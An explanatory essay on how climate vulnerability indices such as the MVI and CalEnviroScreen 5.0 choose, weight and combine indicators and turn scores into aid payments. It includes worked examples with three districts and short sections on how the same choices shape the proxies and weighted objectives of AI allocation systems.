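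Many governments also objected that the index left out debt. The panel replied that a country's total debt is partly its government's choice. It thought the interest rate on foreign debt would qualify, because lenders and financial shocks abroad determine it. But it found the data too poor to use, with hidden loans and missing figures, notably for small islands. It recommended that whoever maintains the index return to the question.

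In *Rabab Fatima's remarks at the meeting on the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index*, the UN's high representative for the least developed, landlocked and small island countries described governments' reactions to the final report as mixed, even within the G77. The General Assembly still adopted the index without a vote, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. Making its use voluntary probably helped it pass.

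### Inherited and chosen weakness

One reason to count only factors outside a government's control is incentives. If run-down clinics raised a country's score, a government would gain by neglecting them, while one that had spent its own money on clinics would lose. Another reason is fairness, since no country chose to have a low coast or a distant market. According to Beynon, the economists who built the Physical Vulnerability to Climate Change Index go further and want allocation formulas to consider only the physical effects of climate change, leaving out social conditions.

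Very few facts about a country are purely inherited. Governments influence child deaths, schooling, sanitation and the number of women in parliament, and the MVI includes all four. The panel averages these figures over five or ten years so that current policy matters less. That removes the effect of one bad budget, but a country whose government neglects its schools for 30 years will still have a poor average. Even the number of disaster victims depends on policy, because a country with good warnings and shelters loses fewer people in the same storm.

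Keeping government choices out of the index also distorts what it measures. One proposed indicator was the share of a country's people who live on low-lying coasts. The panel worried that a rising share could reflect a government's decisions about where people settle, so it used the share of land instead. In a country where 60% of the people live on the 5% of land that is low-lying, the index uses the 5% figure. The panel also counts refugees from abroad but not people displaced inside their own country. A family that flees a war therefore raises the score of the country where it takes refuge only if it crosses a border, however far it travels.

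The panel had reasons for each of these decisions. But while the principle protects a fund against governments that might exploit it, people who live under bad governments get less aid as a result. Beynon suggests that the quality of government is better used to decide how aid reaches a country than how much it gets. Under a neglectful government, the money could go through charities or UN agencies, and its people would not get less because of its record.

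### How far five indices agree

Beynon compared the MVI with four other indices. ND-GAIN, the University of Notre Dame's index, combines vulnerability with a country's readiness to use investment well. The WorldRiskIndex multiplies exposure to natural disasters, including earthquakes, by vulnerability to them. The INFORM Climate Change Index estimates the risk of humanitarian crises, and the Physical Vulnerability to Climate Change Index covers only physical hazards. Beynon first compared the overall scores of all the indices except the physical one, then compared the parts that deal with exposure and vulnerability.

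A correlation of 1 between two indices means that their scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. ND-GAIN and INFORM have a correlation of 0.70 on overall risk and are the only pair above 0.5. The correlation between the MVI and the WorldRiskIndex is -0.40, so countries that score high on one tend to score low on the other.

Only Somalia and Yemen are in the most at-risk quarter of all four overall rankings. Eighteen countries are in the top half of all four, compared with about nine expected by chance if the rankings were unrelated. Agreement is weaker on exposure, where six countries are in the top half of all five rankings and chance would produce about four. Exposure may sound like the most factual part of an index, but each index builder chose different things to measure. For example, ND-GAIN includes projected crop yields and the WorldRiskIndex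 includes tsunamis.

The choice of index changes the overall risk ranking of low-income countries more than that of any other group. On average they rank 21st out of 140 on ND-GAIN, where first is most at risk, but 71st on the WorldRiskIndex. The average rank of small island states varies almost as much, from 51st on the MVI to 99th on INFORM. About 5 billion people live in the most at-risk quarter of countries on the WorldRiskIndex, compared with about 526 million on the MVI, and much of the gap comes from where China and India rank. When Beynon averaged the four overall indices, 23 of the 45 least developed countries were in the most at-risk quarter, but only 3 of the 36 island states. He calls the average "somewhat artificial", and it is hard to say what it measures, since each index was designed to answer a different question.

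Payments follow none of these measures. Between 2016 and 2023, money to help countries adapt to climate change ranged from less than a dollar per person per year to more than $2,400 in Tuvalu. Across 128 countries, the correlation between this money and vulnerability was 0.00, and with overall risk it was -0.07. Extreme cases like Tuvalu can distort a correlation, but Beynon's charts leave it out and still show no clear pattern. This may be partly because development banks favour countries with stronger institutions.

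Beynon recommends that adaptation finance emphasize the least developed and low-income countries more than small islands. In 2022 the islands received about $29 per person and the least developed countries about $10, although average income in the islands was eight times higher. However, UN estimates that Beynon cites show that current funding meets 20% to 29% of adaptation needs in the islands and 23% to 31% in the least developed countries, so donors treat the two groups about equally relative to need. Estimated needs rise with income, though, partly because richer countries have more assets to protect. Whether the islands get too much therefore depends on whether adaptation money is for protecting property or for helping people who can't pay for protection themselves.

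He also recommends that researchers work out why the indices differ and link them to the harm climate change actually does. Until then, he thinks funders should use several indices or an average. Governments would have to agree on any common measure, probably through the UN climate convention. He would keep money for loss and damage separate and base it more on the actual damage, how much of it climate change caused, and the country's ability to respond. That approach would give small islands a stronger claim.

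### When a definition excludes a hazard

CalEnviroScreen 5.0, which OEHHA released in July 2026, has no indicator for heatwaves, wildfires, floods, drought or sea level rise. Many commenters on the draft wanted them. The community organisations that helped design the new version all named climate risk as a priority for future versions, and OEHHA agreed that climate change was already harming Californians.

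CalEnviroScreen measures "cumulative impacts", which California's environmental agency defines as pollution burden together with population characteristics that make people more vulnerable to pollution. OEHHA excluded climate hazards such as heatwaves because it concluded that they "do not fit this definition", and it rejected a tree cover indicator on similar grounds. It will start evaluating climate data in 2027 for possible use in version 6.0, and may consider widening the definition.

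CalEnviroScreen gives the same score to two equally poor and equally polluted farm towns even if one of them has a month of dangerous heat every summer. This limit matters because California uses the index to direct revenue from its carbon market, a climate policy, as well as to study pollution. Some commenters pointed out that grant programmes with a CalEnviroScreen cutoff exclude places whose problems the index doesn't cover.

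OEHHA's caution is defensible. Scores are relative, so adding heat would move some polluted neighbourhoods down the ranking as hot ones moved up. The agency also warns that it did not design the tool for every funding decision, so each grant programme is responsible for checking that the definition behind the index matches the purpose of its funding.

### Gaps in the data

The MVI panel's 10% rule deals with missing data by removing the indicator for every country. Income inequality failed the test because countries without reliable household surveys lack reliable figures, as *Final MVI Presentation* (Rocha, 2023) explains. Violence against women, household savings and access to insurance also dropped out. Removing an indicator has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, even for countries that measured it carefully. The removed indicators are likely to be those that poor countries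 struggle to measure, and they may cover the areas where people in those countries are worst off.

To measure equality between men and women, the panel first chose to compare how many girls and boys finish upper secondary school, but figures were missing for 31 countries, almost 22% of the total. It instead used women's share of seats in parliament, which was available for every country, though the panel did not consider it the best indicator. This measure can miss inequality in education, since women can hold half the seats in a country where rural girls still leave school at 12.

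Another approach is to keep the indicator and fill the gaps, often with the average of the places that did report, but this can distort the ranking. In the three districts, a plain average of exposure, poverty and weak services gives Upland 60, Delta 55 and Coast 50. Suppose nobody has data on Upland's services, perhaps because it has so few clinics to report any. Coast scores 25 on weak services and Delta 55, so an official fills the gap with their average, 40, instead of the true 75. Upland's score falls to 48.3, and it drops from first place to last.

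Filling a gap with the average assumes that a place with no data is typical, and places often lack data because something is wrong there. Skipping the missing indicator isn't much safer. The average of Upland's other two scores is 52.5, which puts it second. An official could instead predict services from poverty, since poor districts usually have bad services. That would help Upland, but it would work against a poor district that had built good clinics and was also missing data.

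The most honest option is to show the range. With the services score unknown, Upland's total could be from 35 to 68.3. That range is too wide to rank Upland, so the government should survey it before sending the money.

Missing data does the most damage when nobody notices it. The draft of CalEnviroScreen 5.0 made the Hunters Point tract look cleaner than it was. It mistakenly omitted some diesel emissions, including those from construction and mining equipment, which had been the main source in the tract. It also left out a large producer of hazardous waste because its address was wrong. OEHHA found both errors after commenters said the figures were suspiciously low. Without people who knew the neighbourhood, the errors might have reached the final version.

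### What a model learns from a proxy

An AI system that allocates aid inherits all of these choices through the quantity its designers train it to predict or maximise. Suppose a fund trains a model to predict recorded disaster victims and sends money where the prediction is highest. Places where officials don't count the dead will look safe. More training will make the model better at predicting the records, so it will underestimate the danger in these places with more confidence.

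A model trained to imitate adaptation funding decisions from 2016 to 2023 would learn very little about vulnerability, because Beynon's figures show almost no relation between the two. The model could match the donors' decisions closely, and so pass an accuracy test, while sending hardly any extra money to the countries most at risk.

When designers choose a proxy, they choose whom to protect, before the model processes any data. They can examine this choice by asking who could suffer serious harm without changing the proxy's value. The MVI, for example, misses families who flee a civil war but stay inside their own country. CalEnviroScreen 5.0 misses residents of a clean but dangerously hot town, and people with asthma who never go to an emergency room, because the index measures asthma by emergency visits. Improving the model won't add these people to the objective. Someone has to decide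 whether to include them, and if designers never consider the question, the objective will leave them out.

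## Scaling, weighting and combining the indicators

The government of the three districts now wants to combine exposure, poverty and weak services into one score for each district. It has data for all three indicators, on scales from 0 to 100 where higher is worse.

| | Exposure | Poverty | Weak services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 95 | 30 | 25 |
| Delta | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Upland | 20 | 85 | 75 |

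All that remains is arithmetic, but the arithmetic alone can put any of the three first.

Index builders usually normalise indicators before weighting and aggregating them, as Germanwatch does in *Climate Risk Index Methodology 2026* (2025), the manual for a ranking of countries by harm from extreme weather. This order is convenient but a little misleading, because a weight has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale it applies to.

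### Putting indicators on one scale

Min-max normalisation is the 0-to-100 scaling from the sea-level example:

score = 100 × (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, a statistical study of six well-known indices, call this the most common method. A popular alternative is the z-score, which measures how far a value lies from the average, in units of the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the values are):

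z = (value − average) ÷ standard deviation

The percentile rank ignores size and records only how many places have a lower value:

percentile = 100 × (places with a lower value) ÷ (all places)

The methods differ most in how they treat extreme values. Suppose storms cost four places each between 1% and 4% of a year's income, and cost a fifth place 90%.

| Loss | Min-max | Min-max with the MVI's outlier rule | Percentile | z-score |
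|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.54 |
| 2% | 1.1 | 16.7 | 20 | −0.51 |
| 3% | 2.2 | 33.3 | 40 | −0.49 |
| 4% | 3.4 | 50 | 60 | −0.46 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 80 | 2.00 |

Min-max scaling still reflects the size of the disaster, but it puts the other four places within the bottom 4 points, so this indicator will hardly affect their order once it is combined with others. Z-scores also bunch those four places together. Paruolo and colleagues add that z-scores from different years stop being comparable if the average or the spread changes.

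The United Nations' *High level panel on the development of a Multidimensional Vulnerability Index* (2024), the final report of the panel that designed the MVI, uses min-max but limits the effect of outliers. It takes the gap between the quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of countries, and adds one and a half times that gap to the upper quartile. Any country beyond this limit gets the maximum score, and a similar rule applies at the lower end. In the example the quartiles are 2% and 4%, so the limit is 7%. If the limit becomes the top of the scale, the four ordinary places are well spread out, but a place that lost 7% of its income would tie with the one that lost 90%. That is a strange result for a fund meant to help after catastrophes.

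CalEnviroScreen uses percentiles, and OEHHA's *CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives five reasons. Percentiles are easy to explain, they suit data of any shape, and the agency can apply them to every indicator. They also don't require confidence in the size of the differences, so a tract in the 30th percentile isn't necessarily three times worse off than one in the 10th. The fifth reason is that a tract should score high for consistently high values on many indicators, not for "just a few extreme ones".

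That last reason is a value judgement. Under it, a tract with ten times as much pesticide as any other ranks only one step above the next-highest tract. The fourth reason is also in some tension with OEHHA's next step, which is to average the percentiles. Averaging treats a gap of 10 percentiles as the same amount of harm wherever it occurs, an assumption OEHHA has just declined to make. The method also hides general progress, because no tract's percentile would change if every tract halved its diesel fumes.

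### What a weight means

In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights determines how large a change in one indicator offsets a change in the other. If exposure has a weight of 0.6 and poverty 0.2, a one-point fall in a district's exposure cancels out a three-point rise in its poverty.

The rate at which two indicators trade off in points also implies a rate at which they trade off in people. Suppose the share of residents living near sea level runs from 0% to 40% across the country's districts, and the poverty rate from 10% to 90%. With min-max scaling and equal weights, one extra resident in a hundred near the sea then counts as much as two extra residents in a hundred in poverty. Nobody chose that rate, which follows from the ranges of the two indicators. If the country acquires an island district where 80% of people live near the sea, the rate becomes one for one, even though the weights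 are unchanged.

The MVI uses equal weights. Some governments asked for unequal ones, but according to the United Nations, the panel found no evidence-based way to choose them fairly. The final report says the panel adopted equal weights "for simplicity's sake" and because it had no clear theoretical reason to do otherwise. Equal weights are easy to defend in a negotiation, because nobody can accuse the panel of choosing them to favour particular countries. But weights determine how much of one indicator makes up for a lack of another, and evidence can't settle what that amount should be, so a lack of evidence doesn't justify equal weights.

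Equal weighting can mean different things depending on how the indicators are grouped. The MVI has 26 indicators in 18 groups called concepts, and it gives equal weights at every layer. Drylands and low-lying coasts share a concept, so each gets half the weight of an indicator that has a concept to itself. Grouping can also change which place ranks first. The plain average of the three indicators puts Upland first. If an official groups poverty and services under a "social" heading, and then weights the social and environmental headings equally, Coast ranks first with 61.3, followed by Delta with 55 and Upland with 50.

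Experts at least have reasons for their weights. In budget allocation, a common method, each expert divides 100 tokens among the indicators. A flood expert knows things about flood deaths that a finance minister doesn't, and the method makes people commit to numbers. Its weakness is that experts divide the tokens by importance, while the formula uses them as exchange rates between indicators. Someone who gives flooding 60 tokens and poverty 20 may only mean that floods are the bigger problem, without having considered whether one point of flooding should offset three points of poverty. Expertise on floods doesn't settle that question, which is mostly not about floods.

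Principal component analysis derives the weights from the data by finding the weighted combination of indicators on which the places differ most. Its appeal is that nobody's preferences enter. But the weights depend on how the indicators happen to vary, and Paruolo and colleagues note that they are hard to interpret and explain. The Product Market Regulation Index, which compares countries' rules for business, was once built with this method but now uses a simpler one. In the three districts, poverty and weak services rise together while exposure falls, so the method would give exposure the opposite sign to the other two. If poverty raised a district's claim, more flooding would therefore lower it.

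A fund could also let people vote on the weights. Since weights are value judgements, there is a good case for asking those who will live with the result. But people know which region they live in, so they can vote for weights that favour it. Most of the country's people live in Coast, and if they vote for whatever helps Coast, nearly all the weight will go to flooding. Keeping the scores secret wouldn't help much, because Coast's residents already know that their region floods. The government would need some way to combine the weights of groups that disagree, which is a problem of its own.

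### Nominal weight and real influence

The weight assigned to an indicator (its nominal weight) can differ greatly from its influence on the scores. Paruolo and colleagues measure influence by how much less the final scores would vary, on average, if the indicator had the same value everywhere.

In one paper's example, a university dean scores professors on publications, teaching and office work, giving each a weight of one third in the belief that this rewards them equally. Suppose the variance of publications (the square of the standard deviation) is seven times that of each of the other two, and the three are uncorrelated. Publications then account for 78% of the variation in the scores, and teaching and office work for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for those two, but its own general formula gives 11%.)

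She can fix this by rescaling all three so that they vary equally. But suppose that professors who do well at teaching also tend to do well at office work, with a correlation of 0.7. Then teaching and office work each have an influence of 66%, and publications 23%. The shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, although their weights and variances are equal.

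Real indices behave like this too. The 2009 Human Development Index, a UN ranking of countries, gave GDP per person a weight of 33% and school enrolment 11%. Its four indicators were so strongly correlated that holding any one fixed would have cut the variation in the index by roughly 80%. Paruolo and colleagues call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". By contrast, two of the five parts of the Sustainable Society Index, on the use of resources and on a "sustainable world", had equal weights, but one had an influence of about two thirds and the other 9%, because some of the parts were negatively correlated.

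An index builder can sometimes repair this by adjusting the weights until the real influence matches the intended one. This works for the Sustainable Society Index, with weights of 16% and 41% on those two parts. For four other indices in the study, it would have required negative weights on some indicators, so no sensible set of weights could have produced the intended influence.

A gap between an indicator's weight and its influence on the ranking is not always a fault. If no district in the country has a hospital, hospitals can't influence the ranking, and they shouldn't, however much they matter. Correlation is more troubling because it can cancel an indicator that the builders meant to count. Equal weights rank the three districts in the reverse of their order on exposure. The district that floods most comes last, even though exposure has a third of the weight, because poverty and weak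 services are correlated and together outweigh it.

### Three kinds of average

The formula that combines the indicators also sets their compensability, or how far a good value on one can cancel a bad value on another. For three indicators a, b and c with equal weights, the usual choices are:

- arithmetic mean: (a + b + c) ÷ 3
- geometric mean: the cube root of a × b × c
- quadratic mean: the square root of (a² + b² + c²) ÷ 3

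Coast's values are 95, 30 and 25. To get their quadratic mean, we square them (9,025, 900 and 625), average the squares (about 3,517), and take the square root, which is 59.3. To get their geometric mean, we multiply the values to get 71,250 and take the cube root, which is 41.5.

Suppose Coast's exposure falls by one point. Under the arithmetic mean, a one-point rise in poverty restores its score. The quadratic mean requires a rise of 3 points, because a point counts for more on the indicator with the higher value, which for Coast is exposure. The geometric mean requires only 0.3, because a point counts for more on the indicator with the lower value.

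The geometric mean is an awkward choice for a vulnerability index. The Human Development Index adopted it in 2010 so that a high income could no longer fully make up for short lives. But high scores on a vulnerability index are bad, so the same formula has the opposite effect and pulls a country's score towards the indicators on which it is least vulnerable.

The MVI panel rejected the geometric mean because it breaks down when a score is 0, and min-max scaling gives at least one country a 0 on each indicator. A landlocked country would score 0 for low-lying coast, and any scores multiplied by that 0 would also become 0, however high they were.

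The panel also rejected the arithmetic mean, because a country's low social vulnerability doesn't offset its high vulnerability to natural hazards. It used the quadratic mean at every layer instead. The panel's example is the concept that combines drylands and low-lying coasts. Countries tend to have a lot of one or the other, never both, so an arithmetic mean makes deserts and atolls alike look moderately exposed. A country scoring 100 on one and 0 on the other gets 50 from the arithmetic mean and 70.7 from the quadratic mean.

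The idea came from *Possible Development and Uses of Multi-Dimensional Vulnerability Indices* (Guillaumont and Wagner, 2021), a UN report that preceded the panel. Guillaumont and Wagner wanted an index that could show a country as very vulnerable even if it was vulnerable in only one respect. They had in mind islands and also the dry countries of the Sahel.

The following year, *Averaging is Key to Build and Use a Multidimensional Vulnerability Index* (Guillaumont, 2022) set out a stronger version, the reversed geometric mean. It subtracts each score from 100, takes the geometric mean of the results, and subtracts that from 100. A country scoring 30, 100 and 20 gets 50 from the arithmetic mean, 61.4 from the quadratic mean and 100 from the reversed geometric mean, because a single score of 100 is enough to bring the result to 100. Guillaumont reports that the share of small island states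 among the most vulnerable countries rises from the arithmetic to the quadratic mean, and again with the reversed geometric mean. He says that the index must use an averaging method of this kind to be acceptable to those states. This doesn't make the method wrong, but it does mean that the people choosing between formulas knew roughly who would gain.

### Objections to the MVI's formula

Guillaumont (2024), who advocates the quadratic mean, argues in *The Multidimensional Vulnerability Index under the lights* that it suits the half of the MVI that measures vulnerability to shocks but not the half that measures lack of resilience. Drought and epidemics are separate dangers, but the sources of resilience can replace one another, so a weakness in one need not be a serious problem. The MVI still gives such a weakness extra weight, as it does with Singapore's scarce cropland.

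Guillaumont would prefer to treat resilience as a fourth dimension, or as a number that multiplies vulnerability. He also thinks that 26 indicators are too many for development banks to accept in an allocation formula. He points out that the index ranks Nepal (110th) as slightly less vulnerable than India (108th). On structural vulnerability alone, Nepal is 98th and India 137th, so the disputed resilience half of the index reverses their order.

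The other objection is that the quadratic mean gives too little extra weight to a country's worst scores. freerangestats.info's *The UN's proposed Multidimensional Vulnerability Index* (2023), a statistical blog post, shows Vanuatu only slightly above the median, despite high scores on natural hazards and a bad run of cyclones. Repeated averaging probably explains much of this. A country that scores 100 on one of the 18 concepts and 40 on all the others would score 66.3 for the dimension concerned, 50.3 for the pillar and 45.5 for the whole index. An arithmetic mean would give 43.3 for the whole index, so the quadratic mean adds about 2 points.

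A two-point difference in score can matter because most countries' scores cluster around the median. The panel reports differences of less than 5% between those in the middle, so a small change in the formula can reorder many of them.

### CalEnviroScreen's multiplication

CalEnviroScreen averages within groups of indicators and then multiplies:

score = pollution burden × population characteristics

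Pollution burden combines exposures, such as dirty air and drinking water, with environmental effects, such as nearby waste sites. Environmental effects get half the weight of exposures because they show that pollutants are present but not that anyone is in contact with them. Because the reason for this weight is stated, critics can dispute it. Population characteristics are the plain average of a health score and a socioeconomic score.

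OEHHA gives the example of a tract in Parlier, near Fresno. The tract averages 64.57 for exposures and 40.96 for environmental effects, which count half as much, so its pollution burden is (64.57 + 20.48) ÷ 1.5 = 56.70. Its health score of 88.54 and socioeconomic score of 81.27 average 84.91. OEHHA divides each of the two results by the highest in the state and multiplies by 10. If the highest values were 80 and 95, Parlier would get 7.09 and 8.94, which multiply to a final score of 63.4 out of 100.

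The agency says that this rescaling ensures that pollution and population contribute equally. By Paruolo and colleagues' reasoning it doesn't, because two scores with the same maximum can still vary by different amounts. If most tracts scored between 4 and 6 on pollution but between 1 and 9 on population, the population score would largely determine the ranking.

The case for multiplying is better. If pollution harms poor or sick people more than others, pollution and vulnerability amplify each other, and adding them would miss this. OEHHA cites a study of older women in which the link between fine particles and heart disease was 50% stronger in poorer neighbourhoods. It also notes that regulators already use multipliers for sensitive groups, since some people may be ten times more sensitive to a chemical than others. OEHHA's further argument that multiplication spreads the scores out more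 is weak, because wider gaps between scores are not in themselves information.

Multiplying the pollution and population scores gives 9 to a tract that scores 9 on pollution and 1 on population, and 25 to a tract that scores 5 on both. Adding them would give both tracts 10. Multiplying also gives zero to a very poor tract with no pollution, which is right for an index of pollution's effects but would be wrong for an anti-poverty fund.

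### Six rules, three winners

A rule modeled on CalEnviroScreen scores each of the three districts by multiplying exposure by the average of poverty and weak services, then dividing by 100.

| Rule | Coast | Delta | Upland | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 50 | 55 | 60 | Upland |
| Arithmetic mean, weights 60/20/20 | 68 | 55 | 44 | Coast |
| Quadratic mean | 59.3 | 55 | 66.5 | Upland |
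| Reversed geometric mean | 70.3 | 55 | 68.9 | Coast |
| Geometric mean | 41.5 | 55 | 50.3 | Delta |
| Exposure × average of the other two | 26.1 | 30.3 | 16 | Delta |

Each district comes first twice, on the same data. A government that picks one of these rules also commits itself to a moral claim.

Using the equal-weight average means accepting that only the total amount of hardship matters, and that a point of flooding is as bad as a point of poverty for everyone, everywhere. The 60/20/20 version also considers only the total, but it counts a point of flooding as three points of poverty. A smaller change in the weights would also move the money. With poverty and services weighted equally, Coast overtakes Upland once exposure's weight rises from 33% to more than about 41%.

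The quadratic mean favours people with one severe problem over people with several moderate ones. The reversed geometric mean goes further, so being close to the worst on any one indicator is nearly enough for a high overall score. This should appeal to someone who thinks that a drowning person has an urgent claim whatever their income.

The geometric mean and the multiplication rule favour people for whom everything is fairly bad, on the ground that hardships compound. A flood does the most damage where people can't recover from it, so Delta, with no strengths to fall back on, comes first. This is a reasonable way to judge future harm, but it is harder to defend as a measure of present need. Under the geometric mean, Upland falls behind Delta only because it seldom floods, and that doesn't help people there who don't have enough food.

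### Weighted sums in an AI objective

AI developers do the same arithmetic when they write a reward function, which a system learns to maximize, or a loss function, which it learns to minimize. Many of these functions are weighted sums, so they also contain exchange rates, whether or not anyone meant to set them.

The rates matter more here because an optimiser acts on them. Suppose a planner can use $1 million either to cut Coast's exposure by 2 points or to cut Upland's poverty by 3. With equal weights, the gain is larger in Upland, so the planner spends every dollar there as long as those costs hold. With weights of 60/20/20, the gain is 1.2 in Coast and 0.6 in Upland, so every dollar goes to Coast.

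Leaving all the weights at 1 still sets a trade-off between the terms. A developer who adds deaths avoided to dollars of damage avoided, with a weight of 1 on each, values a life at one dollar. Rescaling both terms to run from 0 to 1 avoids this absurd result, but the value placed on a life then depends on the largest disaster in the data.

In an AI system's objective, as in an index, a term's weight can differ from its actual influence. If all the plans open to the system save about the same number of lives but differ in cost by millions, the system will choose between them on cost, even if the weight on lives is very large. Developers can check for this before deployment by holding one term fixed at a time and seeing how much the system's choices change.

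The shape of the function matters as much as the weights. Many models that estimate need are trained to minimise the average squared error, which has the same structure as the quadratic mean, so one error of 20 points counts as much as four errors of 10. Overestimating a household's need also counts as much as underestimating it by the same amount, though an overestimate wastes some money and an underestimate may leave a family hungry.

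A model that learns its trade-offs from human choices still has exchange rates between indicators, but they aren't written down anywhere. Developers can estimate them by showing the model pairs of claimants and raising one claimant's poverty until the model switches its choice. They can then show the result to the people responsible for the fund in terms anyone can dispute, such as how many poor households the system would pass over to help one flooded household.

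## Setting thresholds, reserved shares and payment triggers

Suppose the government of the three districts uses the plain average, which gives Coast 50, Delta 55 and Upland 60. Before it can pay anyone, it needs a rule for turning these scores into payments, and the choice of rule can matter more than the scores. In this example the fund holds $10 million, and Coast has 100,000 people, Delta 400,000 and Upland 200,000.

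### From scores to dollars

The simplest rule is a cutoff. If every district scoring above 52 qualifies, Delta and Upland share the money among their 600,000 people at $16.67 per person, and Coast gets nothing.

The government could instead divide the money in proportion to each district's score multiplied by its population. The products are 5 million for Coast, 22 million for Delta and 12 million for Upland, which give $12.82, $14.10 and $15.38 a head. These amounts are close to the $14.29 a head that everyone would get from an equal split, which ignores the scores. If an official left out population and allocated the money in proportion to score alone, Coast's residents would get the most, $30.30 each, despite having the lowest score, because there are so few of them.

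A reserved share sets aside a minimum for a named group. If half the fund is reserved for Coast, each resident there gets $50 and everyone else gets $8.33. A cap limits what each claimant can receive. If the cap is $4 million per district, Delta can't receive the $5.6 million that its score and population would otherwise give it. When officials pass the excess to the other two districts, Upland exceeds the cap too, so Coast gets the rest. The most populous district ends up with half as much per person as the others.

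A queue pays eligible claimants in the order they apply. Suppose each district asks for $25 per person. If Delta applies first, its request uses up the whole fund.

| Rule | Coast | Delta | Upland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 52 | $0 | $16.67 | $16.67 |
| Score × population | $12.82 | $14.10 | $15.38 |
| Score alone | $30.30 | $8.33 | $18.18 |
| Half reserved for Coast | $50 | $8.33 | $8.33 |
| Cap of $4 million per district | $20 | $10 | $20 |
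| Queue, Delta first | $0 | $25 | $0 |
| Queue, Delta last | $25 | $6.25 | $25 |

Many funds combine several of these rules. The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage's *Proposal for the start-up phase* (2025), an options paper that the Loss and Damage Fund's staff wrote for its board, describes the formula of the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries:

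country score = performance × (global benefits)^0.8 × (income per head)^−0.16

Each country's share of the money is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The exponents work as weights, so doubling a country's performance doubles its score, while doubling the environmental benefits it offers the world raises the score by 74%. Doubling its income lowers the score by only about 10%. The facility then applies minimum payments and a ceiling of 6% per country in each subject area. It must repeat this step because each adjustment changes the amount left for the other countries.

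The government could also use an exponent to widen the differences between the three districts' payments. If it raises each score to the tenth power before multiplying by population, Coast gets $4.21 a head, Delta $10.92 and Upland $26.06. An exponent of zero gives everyone the same amount, and a very large one gives almost everything to Upland. The choice of exponent depends on how strongly the government wants to favour the worst-off district over the others, which can't be worked out from the scores.

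### Cutoffs and lost designations

Near a cutoff, a small change in a district's score can cause a large change in payments. If a revision of the data lowers Delta's score from 55 to 51.9, each person there loses the full $16.67 and Upland's payment jumps to $50 a head. Under the proportional rule, the same revision reduces Delta's payment by about 36 cents a head. Cutoffs are still used because they concentrate the money. A payment of $14 a head buys very little flood protection, while $50 might raise a road, and officials can run a programme more cheaply in two districts than in three.

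California combines a cutoff with a reserved share. Its environmental agency, CalEPA, designates census tracts as "disadvantaged communities", mostly those in the top quarter of CalEnviroScreen scores. State law requires at least a quarter of spending from the state's carbon-market fund to go to projects inside the designated tracts. Because the cutoff is a percentile, the number of tracts above it hardly changes, so when one tract rises above it, another must fall below.

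This made the update from version 4.0 to 5.0 alarming for some residents. The 38 high-ranking tracts that moved by more than 30 percentile points must have fallen, since they had no room to rise that far, so all of them dropped out of the top quarter. According to OEHHA, commenters worried that large swings could reflect new census boundaries or revised data rather than cleaner air or better health, and that long-standing environmental justice communities would lose the designation and the funding. They asked the state to explore ways to keep designations from one version to the next.

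When CalEPA drew up its 2022 list from CalEnviroScreen 4.0, it also kept every tract from the 2017 list, whatever the tract's new score. About 300 of some 2,300 designated tracts qualified only because they were on the earlier list. Officials call this a hold-harmless rule, because those who benefited from the old method aren't harmed when it changes.

The rule helps places in the middle of a long project, which can't easily plan around a score that changes suddenly. It also protects residents when the fall is an artefact of the data. But it leaves less money for other claimants. If the government keeps Delta on the list after its score drops to 51.9, Upland's people get $16.67 a head instead of $50. And if an agency keeps every earlier list as well as the new one, the designated area can grow but never shrink, and the reserved share is spread more thinly each time it grows.

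A government could soften a cutoff in less expensive ways. It could set separate lines for entry and exit, so that a district qualifies above 52 but loses its place only below 48. It could reduce payments over several years. Or it could let a place that falls below the cutoff keep its designation only if changes in boundaries or data caused the drop, and end the designation if conditions really improved. This last option requires someone to look into each case, which is a lot of work for 8,000 tracts but not for 38.

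### The fight over a 50% minimum

The Loss and Damage Fund has no score for dividing its start-up money. Its staff put off "the possible use of indices and/or formula-based approaches" until a later phase and offered the board less precise options for 2025 and 2026. One option would reserve 25% to 50% for small island developing states and the least developed countries as a group. Another would reserve a separate share for each of the two, with the percentages left blank. The staff also suggested caps for each type of spending, again with the amounts left blank, and postponed the choice of a cap per country or region.

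Bomzan (2025), in *Loss and Damage Fund Board establishes modalities for start-up phase*, describes the wordings proposed at the board's April 2025 meeting in Barbados. Members from developed countries proposed a "minimum allocation floor of 50%". Members from developing countries proposed "aiming to achieve" 50%, while guarding against too much money going to any one country, group or region. The French co-chair suggested combining the two, with a 50% floor that the staff "will aim to achieve". Members from developed countries objected that an aim is only an intention and can't be a minimum, and some of them reportedly wanted a share as high as 80%.

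The poorest countries and the islands belong to the developing-country group, which was asking for the weaker guarantee. The group cited the fund's limited resources and the risk of over-concentration. Climate Funds Update reports that many of its members also saw a large reserved share as an attempt to keep the fund small. This suspicion had some basis. Members from rich countries moved at the same meeting to cut the start-up sum from around $300 million to $250 million, according to Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund*. They also refused to let the decision mention an expectation that the fund would grow enough to respond "at scale". When Germany's member suggested applying that sentence only to the start-up phase, Egypt's member replied that this confirmed the concern that the fund would last only two years.

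The board nearly lost its quorum before it agreed. Elizabeth Thompson, the member from Barbados, told her colleagues she was "prepared to lock you in this room" (Mersie, 2025, *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year*). The final decision reserves at least 50% for the two groups, "considering the limited resources available", and guards against over-concentration in any country, group of countries or region. The board can review the arrangement.

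A developer turning that sentence into software would have to choose between a minimum and an aim. A minimum is a hard constraint, which rules out any plan that gives the two groups less than half, however good the plan is otherwise. An aim is a term in the objective, which a planner can trade away for large enough gains elsewhere. The negotiators understood this difference and fought over it. The adopted text then adds a second limit, with no number, that could conflict with the first, because the least developed countries and the islands are themselves groups of countries. A board can settle such a conflict when it comes up, but a developer has to specify in advance which limit gives way.

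It's also unclear how generous the 50% minimum is. The two groups make up 49% of the eligible countries, according to Climate Analytics (2025), so the minimum guarantees them about as much as an equal split among countries would. But they have less than a fifth of the developing world's population, so per person the rule looks more like reserving half the fund for Coast.

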